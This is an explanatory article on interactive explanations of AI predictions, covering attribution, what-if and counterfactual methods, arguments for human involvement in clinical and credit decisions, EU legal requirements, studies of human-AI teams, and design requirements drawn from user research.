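# Interactive explanations of AI systems: the case for human involvement, the methods, and tests with users

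## What is an interactive explanation?

An interactive explanation is an account of an AI system's output that a person can steer, question or dispute. It belongs to explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to make the outputs of AI models understandable to people. Much of that work concerns models that predict something about a single case, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether a borrower will repay a loan. A static explanation is shown once in a fixed form, such as a bar chart beside the prediction. An interactive one lets the doctor or loan officer change an input and see how the prediction changes, ask for a different kind of explanation, or object to a reason.

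Researchers disagree about how much a person must be able to do before an explanation counts as interactive. *X-SYS* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), a design for the software behind such explanations, requires only that a user's action change which model or explanation the system shows, compares or tests. The computer scientists Kacper Sokol and Peter Flach, quoted in *ReasonX* (2026), want people to "tweak, tune and personalise" the content so that it answers the questions they have chosen. The definition affects any count of how common interactive explanations are. In the survey *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated* (2024), fewer than half of the interfaces were interactive, and many of the interactive ones only let users click through a sequence that the designers had fixed in advance, which would count as static by Sokol and Flach's standard.

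### Why many models cannot be read

Early medical AI was readable because people wrote its rules by hand. MYCIN, for example, was a 1970s program that used such rules to diagnose bacterial infections. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) reprints one that a doctor can check against a textbook: if the organism is gram-negative in a stain test and round in shape, there is strongly suggestive evidence that it is *Neisseria*.

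Nobody writes the rules of a modern neural network. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights until its outputs fit the data, and according to Labarta and colleagues, what the individual parts come to represent remains largely opaque. Large networks have billions of weights, but even a small network can be hard to explain. Wachter and colleagues trained one with 40 neurons and 941 weights to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They still judged its internal state hard to convey, because the neurons depend on one another in complicated ways. Reading all 941 weights would not help someone understand the prediction for any particular student.

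Lundberg and Lee (2017) observe in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that a simple model is its own best explanation, but a complex one needs a second, simpler model that approximates it, which people read instead. Since an approximation can be wrong, researchers speak of an explanation's faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects what the model computes. Explanations also differ in scope. Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation User Interfaces*, follow the usual division between global explanations, which cover how the model works overall, and local explanations, which cover its prediction for an individual case. A doctor treating a particular patient mostly wants a local explanation.

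### Three ways to explain one prediction

Consider a hypothetical model trained on the Cleveland heart disease data, a public set of about 300 records of people whom doctors examined for narrowed coronary arteries. About 46% of them had the disease, and the model's average prediction is also 46%. For a hypothetical new patient, the model predicts a 70% risk. Why is this patient's predicted risk higher than average?

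Feature attribution gives each input a score for how much it pushed the prediction up or down. ST depression, a dip in one segment of the heart's electrical trace that can mean the heart muscle is short of blood, adds 20 percentage points. The patient's low maximum heart rate during exercise adds 9, and the type of chest pain subtracts 5. Adding these scores to the average of 46% gives the prediction of 70%.

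SHAP, the method that Lundberg and Lee introduced, gets such scores from the Shapley value, which game theorists devised for dividing a joint payoff among players:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr)$$

Here *F* is the set of all inputs, *S* is any group of inputs that leaves out input *i*, and *f*(*S*) is the prediction when only the inputs in *S* are known. The difference at the end is how much the prediction changes when input *i* becomes known too. The fraction weights the groups so that the sum equals the average of this change over every order in which the inputs could become known.

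The order matters because inputs interact. Suppose that ST depression raises this patient's prediction by 17 points if it becomes known before the heart rate, and by 23 points if it becomes known after. Its score is the average, 20. The heart rate adds 6 points if it becomes known before ST depression and 12 if after, so its score is 9. Chest pain type lowers the prediction by 5 points wherever it comes in the order.

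Most models cannot run with an input left blank, so SHAP averages the predictions over values that the missing inputs might have had. The number of groups doubles with each extra input, so software usually estimates the scores. The argument for the formula is Lundberg and Lee's proof that, among explanations that add up one score per input, only Shapley values meet three conditions at once: the scores account for the whole prediction, a missing input scores zero, and an input's score never falls if the model changes so that the input contributes more. LIME, the other common method, fits a small linear model to the complex model's behaviour around one case, and its usual settings do not guarantee all three conditions.

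What-if analysis starts from the user's own question. To find out how a lower ST depression would affect the prediction, the clinician changes the value from 2.5 millimetres to 0.5, and the predicted risk drops from 70% to 40%. She could not have worked this out by subtracting the attribution score of 20 from 70, because that score compares knowing this patient's value with not knowing it, while her edit compares two particular values.

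A counterfactual explanation leaves the search to the computer, which looks for a small change to the inputs that would have changed the outcome. The standard example comes from Wachter and colleagues: a bank refused a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000, and would have granted it at £45,000. To find such a statement for a case *x*, they hold the model fixed and look for a nearby case *x′* whose prediction reaches the target *y′*:

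$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises straying from the original case. The program solves for *x′*, raises λ, and repeats until the prediction is close enough to the target. The suggested distance *d* adds up the absolute change in each input, after dividing it by how much that input typically varies in the data. This tends to produce answers that alter only a few inputs, which people can understand more easily. For the heart patient, with a target just below 50%, the search might return an ST depression of 1.1 millimetres and leave the other inputs unchanged.

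A counterfactual search may also return impossible values. With a cruder distance measure, the search on the law school network produced students with a race of 0.3, although the data allowed only 0 or 1. When Wachter and colleagues forced race to take one of those two values, one student's grade average came out at −1.6. The same run still showed that the model's treatment of Black students depended on race, because the nearest case with an average predicted score always had a different race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race played no part, because it describes only one way to reach the target.

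A counterfactual describes how the model's output would change if its inputs were different, not what would happen in the world, and the method needs no knowledge of causes. For example, typing in a lower ST depression would reduce the model's output without changing the patient's arteries.

Authors do not always distinguish counterfactuals from interactive what-if exploration. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) treats the two as related but distinct, whereas Cappuccio and colleagues describe counterfactuals as answers to "what-if" questions. In practice, the user chooses the change in what-if exploration, while the system chooses it in a counterfactual.

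### Two kinds of loop

The clinician now objects to the 9 points from the heart rate. The patient reached only 120 beats a minute in the exercise test, but he takes a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart, so she attributes the low figure to the drug rather than the disease.

When she asked about ST depression earlier, she was exploring the model, which changed her understanding of how it behaves but not the model itself. Her objection is that the model should treat the heart rate differently, and its effect depends on how the engineers built the system. If the system supports only exploration, she can enter 160 beats, her guess at what he would have managed without the drug, see a risk of 54%, and take that into account in her decision. The model will still give the next patient on beta-blockers extra points for a slow heart. If the system supports correction, her answer goes back into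 the model, for instance through retraining, and the next patient's prediction changes too. Users can tell the two kinds of system apart by entering the same case before and after the exchange and checking whether the prediction differs.

*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) makes nearly the same distinction, between users inspecting explanations and users correcting them. One of its examples of correction is EluciDebug, which lets people change the weights of a model's features. Inspection seems to have received more attention than correction. The literature review *From explainable to interactive AI* found that most studies explain how a system operates and sometimes let users contest a decision, but often overlook ways for users to adapt the system's internal mechanics.

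Changing a system's input data is easily confused with changing how the system works. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) lists the things people do with AI systems, with separate entries for putting in new data, correcting an error and modifying how the algorithm operates. Yet the last entry includes altering data inputs as well as variable weights. Correcting the heart patient's mistyped heart rate changes only his prediction, while lowering the weight on heart rate changes the predictions for every patient.

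That reach also means a mistaken correction can do more harm. Doctors prescribe beta-blockers largely to people with heart trouble or high blood pressure, so a low heart rate caused by the drug may still be a fair sign of disease in the data. The clinician could be right about the cause of the low heart rate and still make the model's predictions worse with the correction.

### Selective, mutable and dialogic interaction

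Another way to sort interactions is by the part they play in a person's thinking. In *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI*, Bertrand, Viard and colleagues (2023) did this for 48 studies that tested interactive explanations with users. They sorted the interactions into three roles, selective, mutable and dialogic, and found that interactive explanations improved the joint performance of people and AI but took more time.

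Interaction is selective when the person chooses which part of an explanation to look at. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) made mock-ups of explanations for a model that identifies birds in photographs. One version has a slider that hides or shows parts of the explanation according to their importance. The slider changes only how much of the explanation the user sees. A clinician with a dozen measurements on screen could use such a slider to show only the three with the highest importance scores.

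In mutable interaction, the user changes something and the explanation changes in response. Another version of the bird mock-up has a menu for each of six parts of the bird. Each menu offers the original appearance or an alternative, such as a blue wing instead of a red one, so there are 64 possible birds. The explanation and the predicted species update whenever an edit affects them. Panigrahi and colleagues call this version "Counterfactuals", but it is what-if analysis because the user picks the edits. In 61 of 72 trials, participants changed one part at a time and put it back before trying the next, because making several edits at once left them unsure which had mattered.

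In dialogic interaction, the user asks questions and the system replies. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) made an early case for it, with a sample conversation about a classifier that tells dogs from fish. The paper argued that the best explanation depends on the audience. A house-buyer whose mortgage application was rejected and a developer looking for a bug have different concerns, so the system should take follow-up questions from both. In the same year, Sokol and Flach had a working tool that people query by voice or chat. According to *ReasonX*, it replies in natural language.

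These roles classify interactions separately from the two loops. The clinician's edit to ST depression is a mutable interaction that leaves the model unchanged. Her objection about the beta-blocker is part of a dialogue and may or may not change the model.

### What "human in the loop" means

The phrase "human in the loop" covers any arrangement in which a person's input affects the explanation, the decision or the model itself. Some XAI authors use it where the input affects only the explanation. *From Embeddings to Exploration* (Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LAPEX, a tool for exploring how an image classifier behaves. A second neural network generates images that lie between the classifier's training images. The user picks a point on a map, and LAPEX displays the image for that point and the classifier's label for it. The loop consists of the user's rounds of guessing,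 probing and revising, and the classifier never changes.

The term "interactive explanation" has a stronger sense in interactive machine learning, where people shape a model through repeated exchanges with it. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Alkan and colleagues, 2022) surveys methods that add explanations to those exchanges, so that people see the model's reasons and can respond to them.

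Labelling data also puts human input into a model, but it gives the model much less information. A labeller looks at a record and enters the right answer, disease or no disease, usually without seeing any prediction or the reasons behind it. Suppose a later scan finds the invented patient's arteries clear. The label "no disease" shows that 70% was too high but not which measurement was misleading, so retraining on it might reduce the weight on ST depression, where there was no fault. The clinician's remark about the beta-blocker points to the heart rate. Teso and colleagues call human explanations a very rich source of supervision for this sort of reason, and add that people who know of a model's bugs can suggest effective improvements.

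Dix (2025) describes a small working example in *Query-by-Browsing has user explanations*. Query-by-Browsing infers a database query from records that the user labels as wanted or unwanted. Dix had already written about the system's explanations to the user. In the version he released in March 2025, the user can also give explanations to the system by indicating which features of a labelled record are significant.

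## Why is a person said to be needed in the loop?

People who want a clinician to question and correct a model, as in the heart example, usually argue that explaining is a social activity, that experts know things missing from the data, or that somebody has to answer for the decision. These reasons support different roles. A patient can need an explanation without making the decision, and an expert can correct a model once without having to approve each of its predictions.

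### Explanation as a conversation

The first argument comes from social science, mostly by way of Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on how people explain things to one another. It runs roughly like this:

1. Someone who asks why a thing happened wants to know why it happened rather than something else they had expected.
2. People expect different things, so the same words can ask different questions.
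3. Nobody wants the full list of causes, so the explainer selects a few that suit the question and the listener.
4. Therefore an explanation fixed before anyone asks cannot suit everyone, and a system should let people say what they want explained.

*Explainable AI* (2017) puts the question in the general form "Why P rather than Q?" and cites Hilton (1990) for the claim that all why-questions have this form. In the heart example, a doctor who has never met the patient may ask why the model predicts 70% rather than the average of 46%. The attribution scores answer that question. Another doctor, who remembers that the model predicted 50% last year, wants to know why the figure has risen. If only the ST depression has changed since then, that change is the whole answer. Lipton (1990) thought contrastive questions were often easier to answer because the explainer needs only the difference between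 two cases, not every cause.

Hilton also treated explanation as a form of conversation, in which a good answer must be relevant to the focus of the question. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) argues that interactivity is essential because explanation is social.

One fixed explanation cannot suit everyone, but dialogue does not seem necessary in every case, because sometimes nearly everyone has the same question. Most people who are refused a loan want to know why the bank refused them rather than lending, and a letter with a sensible counterfactual answers that. Interaction matters more when the people asking differ or when one answer prompts another question. Miller accepted that designers could not apply his findings in every system.

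The premises also describe how people explain, but explaining that way may not help them decide well. Miller notes that people select causes in a biased way. A system that imitated them by choosing the reasons a doctor finds most natural could make a wrong prediction harder to reject.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021) that current explanation methods cannot assure a doctor that a decision about an individual patient is right. A heat map on a chest X-ray may highlight a patch of lung, but the doctor still has to guess what about that patch affected the prediction, and she may assume it was whatever she would have looked for herself. They thought that carefully validating a model's performance was a better safeguard.

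Interaction answers part of this objection. When a doctor edits an input, the program reruns the model itself, so the new prediction is not an approximation. If the predicted risk drops sharply when she covers a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray, she has good reason to distrust the original prediction. But the prediction may still be wrong even if she tries several edits and finds nothing odd. The problem has persisted since 2021. The review *Machine learning-driven cancer diagnostics with improved robustness and interpretability* describes many explanations as approximations that do not guarantee a causal interpretation, and calls for prospective clinical studies of whether they improve diagnosis. The argument from conversation is a good reason to let people ask questions, but asking questions does not make their decisions safe.

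### What experts know and the data do not show

The best-known example of missing knowledge is a pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, tell the story. In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived.)

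A less accurate system that learned human-readable rules had inferred that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients in the data, because hospitals had usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent home the kind of patients who had survived because of intensive care.

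The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to remove it. They abandoned the networks anyway because they could not tell what similar patterns the networks contained. For instance, pregnant women might also have received unusually aggressive treatment, which could have produced such a pattern. The team chose logistic regression, where they could change the weight on asthma by hand.

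As an argument for human involvement, the case looks like this:

1. Medical records show what happened to patients under past treatment, and often leave out why.
2. A model trained on the records alone learns patterns that may fail once its predictions start to change the treatment.
3. Some experts know how the patients in the records were treated and why.
4. Therefore an expert should inspect the model, and be able to correct it, before anyone relies on it.

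Ordinary testing would not have caught the mistake. Researchers usually test a model on records kept out of its training, but here those records came from the same pool of patients, so the asthma rule would have made the model look more accurate. Whether the rule was wrong also depended on how the model would be used. In his slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana calls the unrepaired model a good one for health insurers, who can use a forecast of what happens under normal care. A doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs to know what would happen without that care. No amount of extra data from the same hospitals would have shown which of these forecasts was needed.

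Holzinger (2016), in *Interactive machine learning for health informatics*, gave a different reason for having a doctor in the loop. Automatic methods need many examples, but in medicine there are sometimes only small datasets or rare events to learn from. He proposed algorithms that improve their learning by interacting with "agents", who may be human experts. In this argument the expert makes up for scarce data, so more data, or a model already trained on other data, could make the expert unnecessary.

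That has partly happened. A model in 2016 typically learned from one dataset, whereas today's general models have also learned from a vast amount of medical text. Even in 2022, *Digital Transformation in Smart Farm and Forest Operations Needs Human-Centered AI* claimed only that experts can "sometimes—not always, of course" contribute experience and context that the best algorithms lacked. A general model's training text will often cover common medical knowledge, perhaps including the asthma case, but it is less likely to cover the habits of a particular hospital. In the pneumonia data, for example, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, because staff entered zero when they did not measure it or assumed that it was normal.

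In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can read by design, not for explanations added to models that nobody can read. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly could replace it, but one that doesn't match is wrong somewhere, and the user may not know where. She also denies that readable models must be less accurate, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns.

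The pneumonia data support her. Caruana and colleagues returned to 14,199 of the patients with a readable model of this form:

$$g(E[y])=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i\neq j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Here *E*[*y*] is the predicted probability of death, and *g* converts it to a scale on which contributions add up. Each *f*<sub>*j*</sub> can be plotted as a curve showing how one input raises or lowers the risk, and each *f*<sub>*ij*</sub> as a heat map for a pair of inputs. This model reached an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 of random forests, whose results are hard to interpret. It too learned that asthma lowers risk, and it had similar terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, where Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause. Because the terms add up, an expert can set the asthma term to zero without changing the others.

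Rudin's objection is strong where a readable model would do as well as an explained black box, but it does not remove the need for an expert. Even with the asthma term visible on the screen, someone had to find it suspicious and know about intensive care. Readable models are also harder to apply to scans and free text, where the inputs are pixels and words rather than a few dozen named measurements.

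In the asthma case, the expert worked on the model before any patient depended on it. The case doesn't show that a doctor should approve or overrule each prediction afterwards, though people sometimes read more into it than it supports.

### Who answers for the decision

The third argument concerns responsibility and does not assume that people are better at the task:

1. Someone whom a decision seriously affects is owed reasons and a way to challenge it.
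2. Courts and professional bodies can hold people and organisations responsible, but not software.
3. Nobody can justify or reverse a decision that they do not understand or have no power to change.
4. Therefore a person who understands the system's output, and has authority over it, must take part.

European Union law follows this reasoning fairly closely. Article 22 of its data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. One exception is when a contract requires such a decision, but the person can still ask a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result.

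In an earlier case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for lenders to avoid these requirements by having an employee sign off on a credit score. According to Mondaq's *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the score itself counts as the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

In 2025 the same court ruled on what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The explanation must enable the customer to "understand and challenge the automated decision", according to the court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that a company must describe the "procedure and principles" it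 used clearly enough for people to tell which of their data went into the result. If the company thinks this would reveal a trade secret, it must inform an authority or court, which weighs the secret against the customer's right to an explanation.

Under the judgment in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), giving people a complicated formula is not enough to explain a decision. The judgment suggests that it could be enough to tell them how much a change in their data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The ruling does not require the explanation to be interactive, so a well-written letter might satisfy it.

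Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. If an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly harms someone's interests, Article 86 lets that person ask for a clear explanation of the part the AI played and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right applies even when a human made the final decision. It covers the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, but generally not AI in medical devices, which the Act regulates separately.

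Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices, according to Cobalt's *digital omnibus on ai*. Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Article 86's start date remains 2 August 2026. However, the EU postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use the right Article 86 grants before December 2027.

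Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) challenges the third premise even for cases where a person has the authority to reverse the system's decisions. Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. They accept bad advice, reject good advice, and do not reliably notice when an algorithm is unfair. The policies can then do harm, because human approval makes a flawed system look acceptable and shifts the blame from those who chose it to the employee who failed to catch its error. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before relying on it.

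One reply to Green is that his evidence mainly concerns people who review an algorithm's advice case by case. Someone who hears an appeal is in a better position, since the applicant can bring new information, such as proof that a debt belongs to another person of the same name. The principle that somebody must answer for a decision also holds despite evidence that people do it badly. But merely putting a person in front of a screen does not meet the law's aim, and Green's demand for evidence seems right.

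### When the AI is the better diagnostician

The most serious objection extends Green's. If the AI makes better decisions than the person, giving the person the final say may cause harm, such as missed diagnoses in medicine.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best summary of the older evidence. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

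The average combines gains on some tasks with losses on others. Where people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both, by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54 standard deviations. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%. They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

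Simple arithmetic shows why a good AI is hard to improve on. Let *a* be the share of cases the AI gets right alone, *c* the share of its errors that the doctor puts right, and *w* the share of its correct answers that she replaces with wrong ones. Together they are right in this share of cases:

$$a+(1-a)\,c-a\,w$$

Suppose the doctor corrects half of the AI's errors and spoils one in ten of its correct answers. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, the pair is right 78% of the time. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the pair is right only 88% of the time, which is worse than the AI alone. The doctor is as skilled as before, but she now has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil.

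Vaccaro and colleagues found that providing explanations, which might be expected to help her tell the two apart, made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together. However, they did not separate static explanations from interactive ones, and the experiments varied greatly. Most involved choosing among fixed options. For tasks such as writing or making images, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, though the gain could have been due to chance.

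These experiments used AI systems from 2023 or earlier, and the gap has since widened in at least one part of medicine. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), a simulated panel of clinical experts decides what to ask the patient, which tests to order and, after each result, what to do next. On more than 300 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could look things up. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

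Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) notes that the cases were simulated and that the physicians were not specialists working together, as they might on such cases in a hospital. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the study did not establish what would happen to patients and that a hospital study is planned. Specialists would presumably narrow the gap, but a lead of 47 percentage points is large, and rare diseases cannot explain the 33-point lead on emergency cases. It is reasonable to treat the AI as better than a generalist at diagnosis from this kind of information. If so, the older experiments suggest that a generalist with the final say would often make the result worse.

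The argument from conversation, unlike some other arguments for human involvement, hardly depends on the person being the better diagnostician. However accurate the AI is, a patient choosing between surgery and tablets needs to understand the diagnosis and its uncertainty, and the choice depends partly on what risks the patient is willing to take. This is a reason to explain things to people and let them ask questions, but it doesn't give the doctor any special claim to overrule a diagnosis, and the AI could do much of the explaining itself.

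Holzinger's version of the argument from expert knowledge is much weaker where the AI already does better on rare cases. It still applies when the clinician has information the system lacks, such as the heart patient's beta-blocker if nobody had recorded it. Even then, she would often do better to enter the drug and let the system update its estimate than to substitute her own. MAI-DxO already requests information as it runs, so part of her role becomes examining the patient and supplying accurate answers. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise recommend giving people and AI the parts of a task that each does best, although only 3 of their 106 experiments had tried this, with inconclusive results. Miller has since proposed a different approach, "evaluative AI", which presents evidence for and against each option instead of a recommendation.

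The lesson of the asthma case also still applies, because a system can predict extremely well on a test and still predict the wrong thing for the decision at hand. Someone has to check for this before a hospital adopts the system, and again when treatment changes. An AI could help with the check, and might eventually do it better than people.

Of the arguments for keeping a person in the loop, the one about responsibility is weakened least by improvements in AI. A hospital that uses MAI-DxO chose to do so, and a patient harmed by the system needs someone who can explain what happened and put it right. A doctor does not have to diagnose every case again to meet that need. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to reverse the output, but not that they do so whenever they disagree. A hospital could tell its doctors to overrule the system only on stated grounds, such as a missing fact or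 a faulty test, and compare the outcomes of those cases with what the system had advised. If the doctors were wrong more often than the AI, the hospital would have to change the grounds.

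## What must an interactive explanation method provide?

A doctor who may overrule a system only on stated grounds, such as a missing fact, needs to find out which facts the system used and how they affected its answer. Several groups of researchers have listed what an explanation must provide to support this kind of questioning.

Some of the ideas go back to rule-based programs like MYCIN. Moore and Paris proposed that such programs should explain themselves in natural language, take follow-up questions, have several ways of explaining, and take into account the user's knowledge, goals and earlier questions. *Human-XAI Interaction* (Chromik and Butz, 2021) reviewed 91 publications and turned these four requirements into design principles. Kulesza and colleagues (2015) focused more on correction. Their principles, which guided EluciDebug, call for explanations that are sound and complete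 but don't overwhelm the user, and for corrections that are actionable, reversible and incremental. Sokol and Flach (2020) stressed tailoring the explanation to the person. *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues, 2022) added that a system should reliably indicate how confident it is in each explanation.

The lists overlap a good deal, and together they come to about eight requirements:

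1. The system answers the question the user asked. A borrower who wants to know how to get the loan gains little from a list of reasons for the refusal. Designers can record what people ask during real work and count how many of the questions the system answers.
2. The explanation is faithful, or "sound" in Kulesza and colleagues' term. A false account sends the doctor to check the wrong measurement. One test is to change the inputs that the explanation ranks as important and see whether the prediction moves more than it does when other inputs change.
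3. The user can see how reliable the explanation is, as well as the prediction. Many explanations are approximations, and a bad one looks the same on the screen as a good one. Explanations that the system marks as reliable should pass the faithfulness test more often than the rest.
4. The explanation is short at first and complete on request, because too much detail buries the main reason and too little can hide the evidence against it. Designers can time how long users take to find the main reason, then check that they can reach everything else that affected the prediction.
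5. The system keeps track of the conversation, since people ask follow-up questions in shorthand. If a doctor has been asking about one patient and types "What if he were older?", the answer should be about that patient.
6. The explanation suits the user. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (2026) gives the example of an endoscopist who needs to see where a lesion is, a pathologist who needs to trace the evidence in the tissue, and a patient who needs to know in plain language whether the result changes the options. Each group has to test the explanation on its own task.
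7. The user can do something with the explanation. Telling a man of 60 that his risk would be lower at 40 doesn't help him. Researchers can ask users what they would do next, and ask independent experts whether that step is possible and sensible.
8. If people can correct the model, their corrections take effect in small steps and they can undo them. A mistaken correction changes the predictions for later patients too. The check is to make a correction, note which predictions change, undo it, and confirm that the old predictions return.

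Faithfulness matters most, because a quick and well-tailored answer that misdescribes the model may be worse than no answer. Kulesza and colleagues use "actionable" to refer to what the user can do to the model, whereas clinicians usually mean what they can do for the patient, so an explanation can be actionable in one sense but not the other.

### The questions people ask

Designers who want to know which questions to expect often start from a question bank that Liao and colleagues published in 2020. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues, 2023) reports that Liao's team drafted an initial set of questions and then interviewed 20 design practitioners who worked on AI products at IBM. The bank holds 49 questions in nine categories, plus a group of others. The table applies the nine categories to the heart patient from earlier.

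| Category | A question about the heart patient | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Which patients did the model learn from? | A description of the training data |
| Output | Does 70% refer to disease now or in the future? | The system's documentation |
| Performance | How often is the model wrong about men of his age? | Test results for that group |
| How | How does the model generally use heart rate? | A global explanation |
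| Why | Why is his predicted risk 70%? | Feature attribution |
| Why not | Why is it not below 50%? | A comparison with a low-risk case |
| What if | What if his ST depression were 0.5 millimetres? | What-if analysis |
| How to be that | What would bring the prediction below 50%? | A counterfactual explanation |
| How to still be this | Which results could change and leave it above 50%? | A rule giving sufficient conditions |

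No single method answers all nine, which is a good reason to follow Chromik and Butz's advice and offer several. Some answers don't come from an explanation algorithm. For example, a doctor who asks how often the model is wrong needs test results, which a bar chart of SHAP scores doesn't provide.

Liao's team had asked designers what users wanted to know. Sipos and colleagues instead watched 12 art historians search museum collections with an image retrieval tool for about 25 minutes each. The participants thought aloud while doing a search from their own research, and nobody prompted them to ask for explanations. When the researchers matched these remarks to the 49 questions in the bank, they added 11 more for needs it did not cover. Several of the new questions were about ordinary use, such as what a button does or why pictures appeared before the user had searched.

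Two of the other additions also matter beyond image search. People asked who was responsible for the system and whether it learned from their use of it, which determines whether they can correct the model or only explore it. The study covered one tool and 12 people, so it cannot show how common these questions are elsewhere, but it suggests that interviewing designers is not enough. Sipos and colleagues also had trouble telling some of the original questions apart, such as "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?", so counts of how many systems answer each type of question are rough.

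### What professionals ask for

Lakkaraju and colleagues found the strongest demand for dialogue in half-hour interviews with 26 people who regularly used explanation methods at work. Fourteen were doctors who also did research and used the methods to understand diagnostic models, and 12 were policy researchers who studied models for financial decisions such as loan approvals. All but two of the 26 brought up interactive dialogue before the interviewers did.

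Of the 26 participants, 25 disliked being unable to hold a conversation with an explanation, and 24 disliked not knowing how accurate it was. "I don't know anything about how correct the explanation is!" one complained. Twenty-four wanted a dialogue system they could use without writing commands, 24 wanted it to describe the accuracy of its explanations, 23 wanted it to remember the context, and 21 wanted answers in real time. Seventeen thought the system should choose the explanation method for them.

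The request for accuracy figures is understandable, because the participants couldn't judge for themselves when an explanation was likely to be wrong. All 26 had used methods such as LIME and SHAP, but only 11 said they understood the technical details of LIME, and none understood those of any other method. Their enthusiasm for dialogue is weaker evidence, because they were describing a system they imagined, and people who use explanation tools every week are likely to want better ones.

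Clinicians who would use a tool on their patients seem to want something more limited. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and act on it within their existing work, while the AI experts cared more about technical characteristics and performance figures. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (2026), a review of hospital staff's views, cites two studies in which participants wanted to understand the output but had no interest in the model. In *A Proposed Participatory Framework for Explainable AI in mHealth* (2026), which covers health apps, a doctor asked developers not to list 10 or 20 diagnoses but to "show what's most likely and explain why".

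Clinicians need more than instructions. They also need the part of the model's reasoning that bears on their next step. The heart patient's doctor has no use for the number of neurons in the model, but unless she knows that the low heart rate raised the prediction, she can't work out that the beta-blocker might have skewed it. She also needs a permitted way to respond. The Dutch clinicians reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with uncertainty or errors in a system's output, and an explanation can't make up for that.

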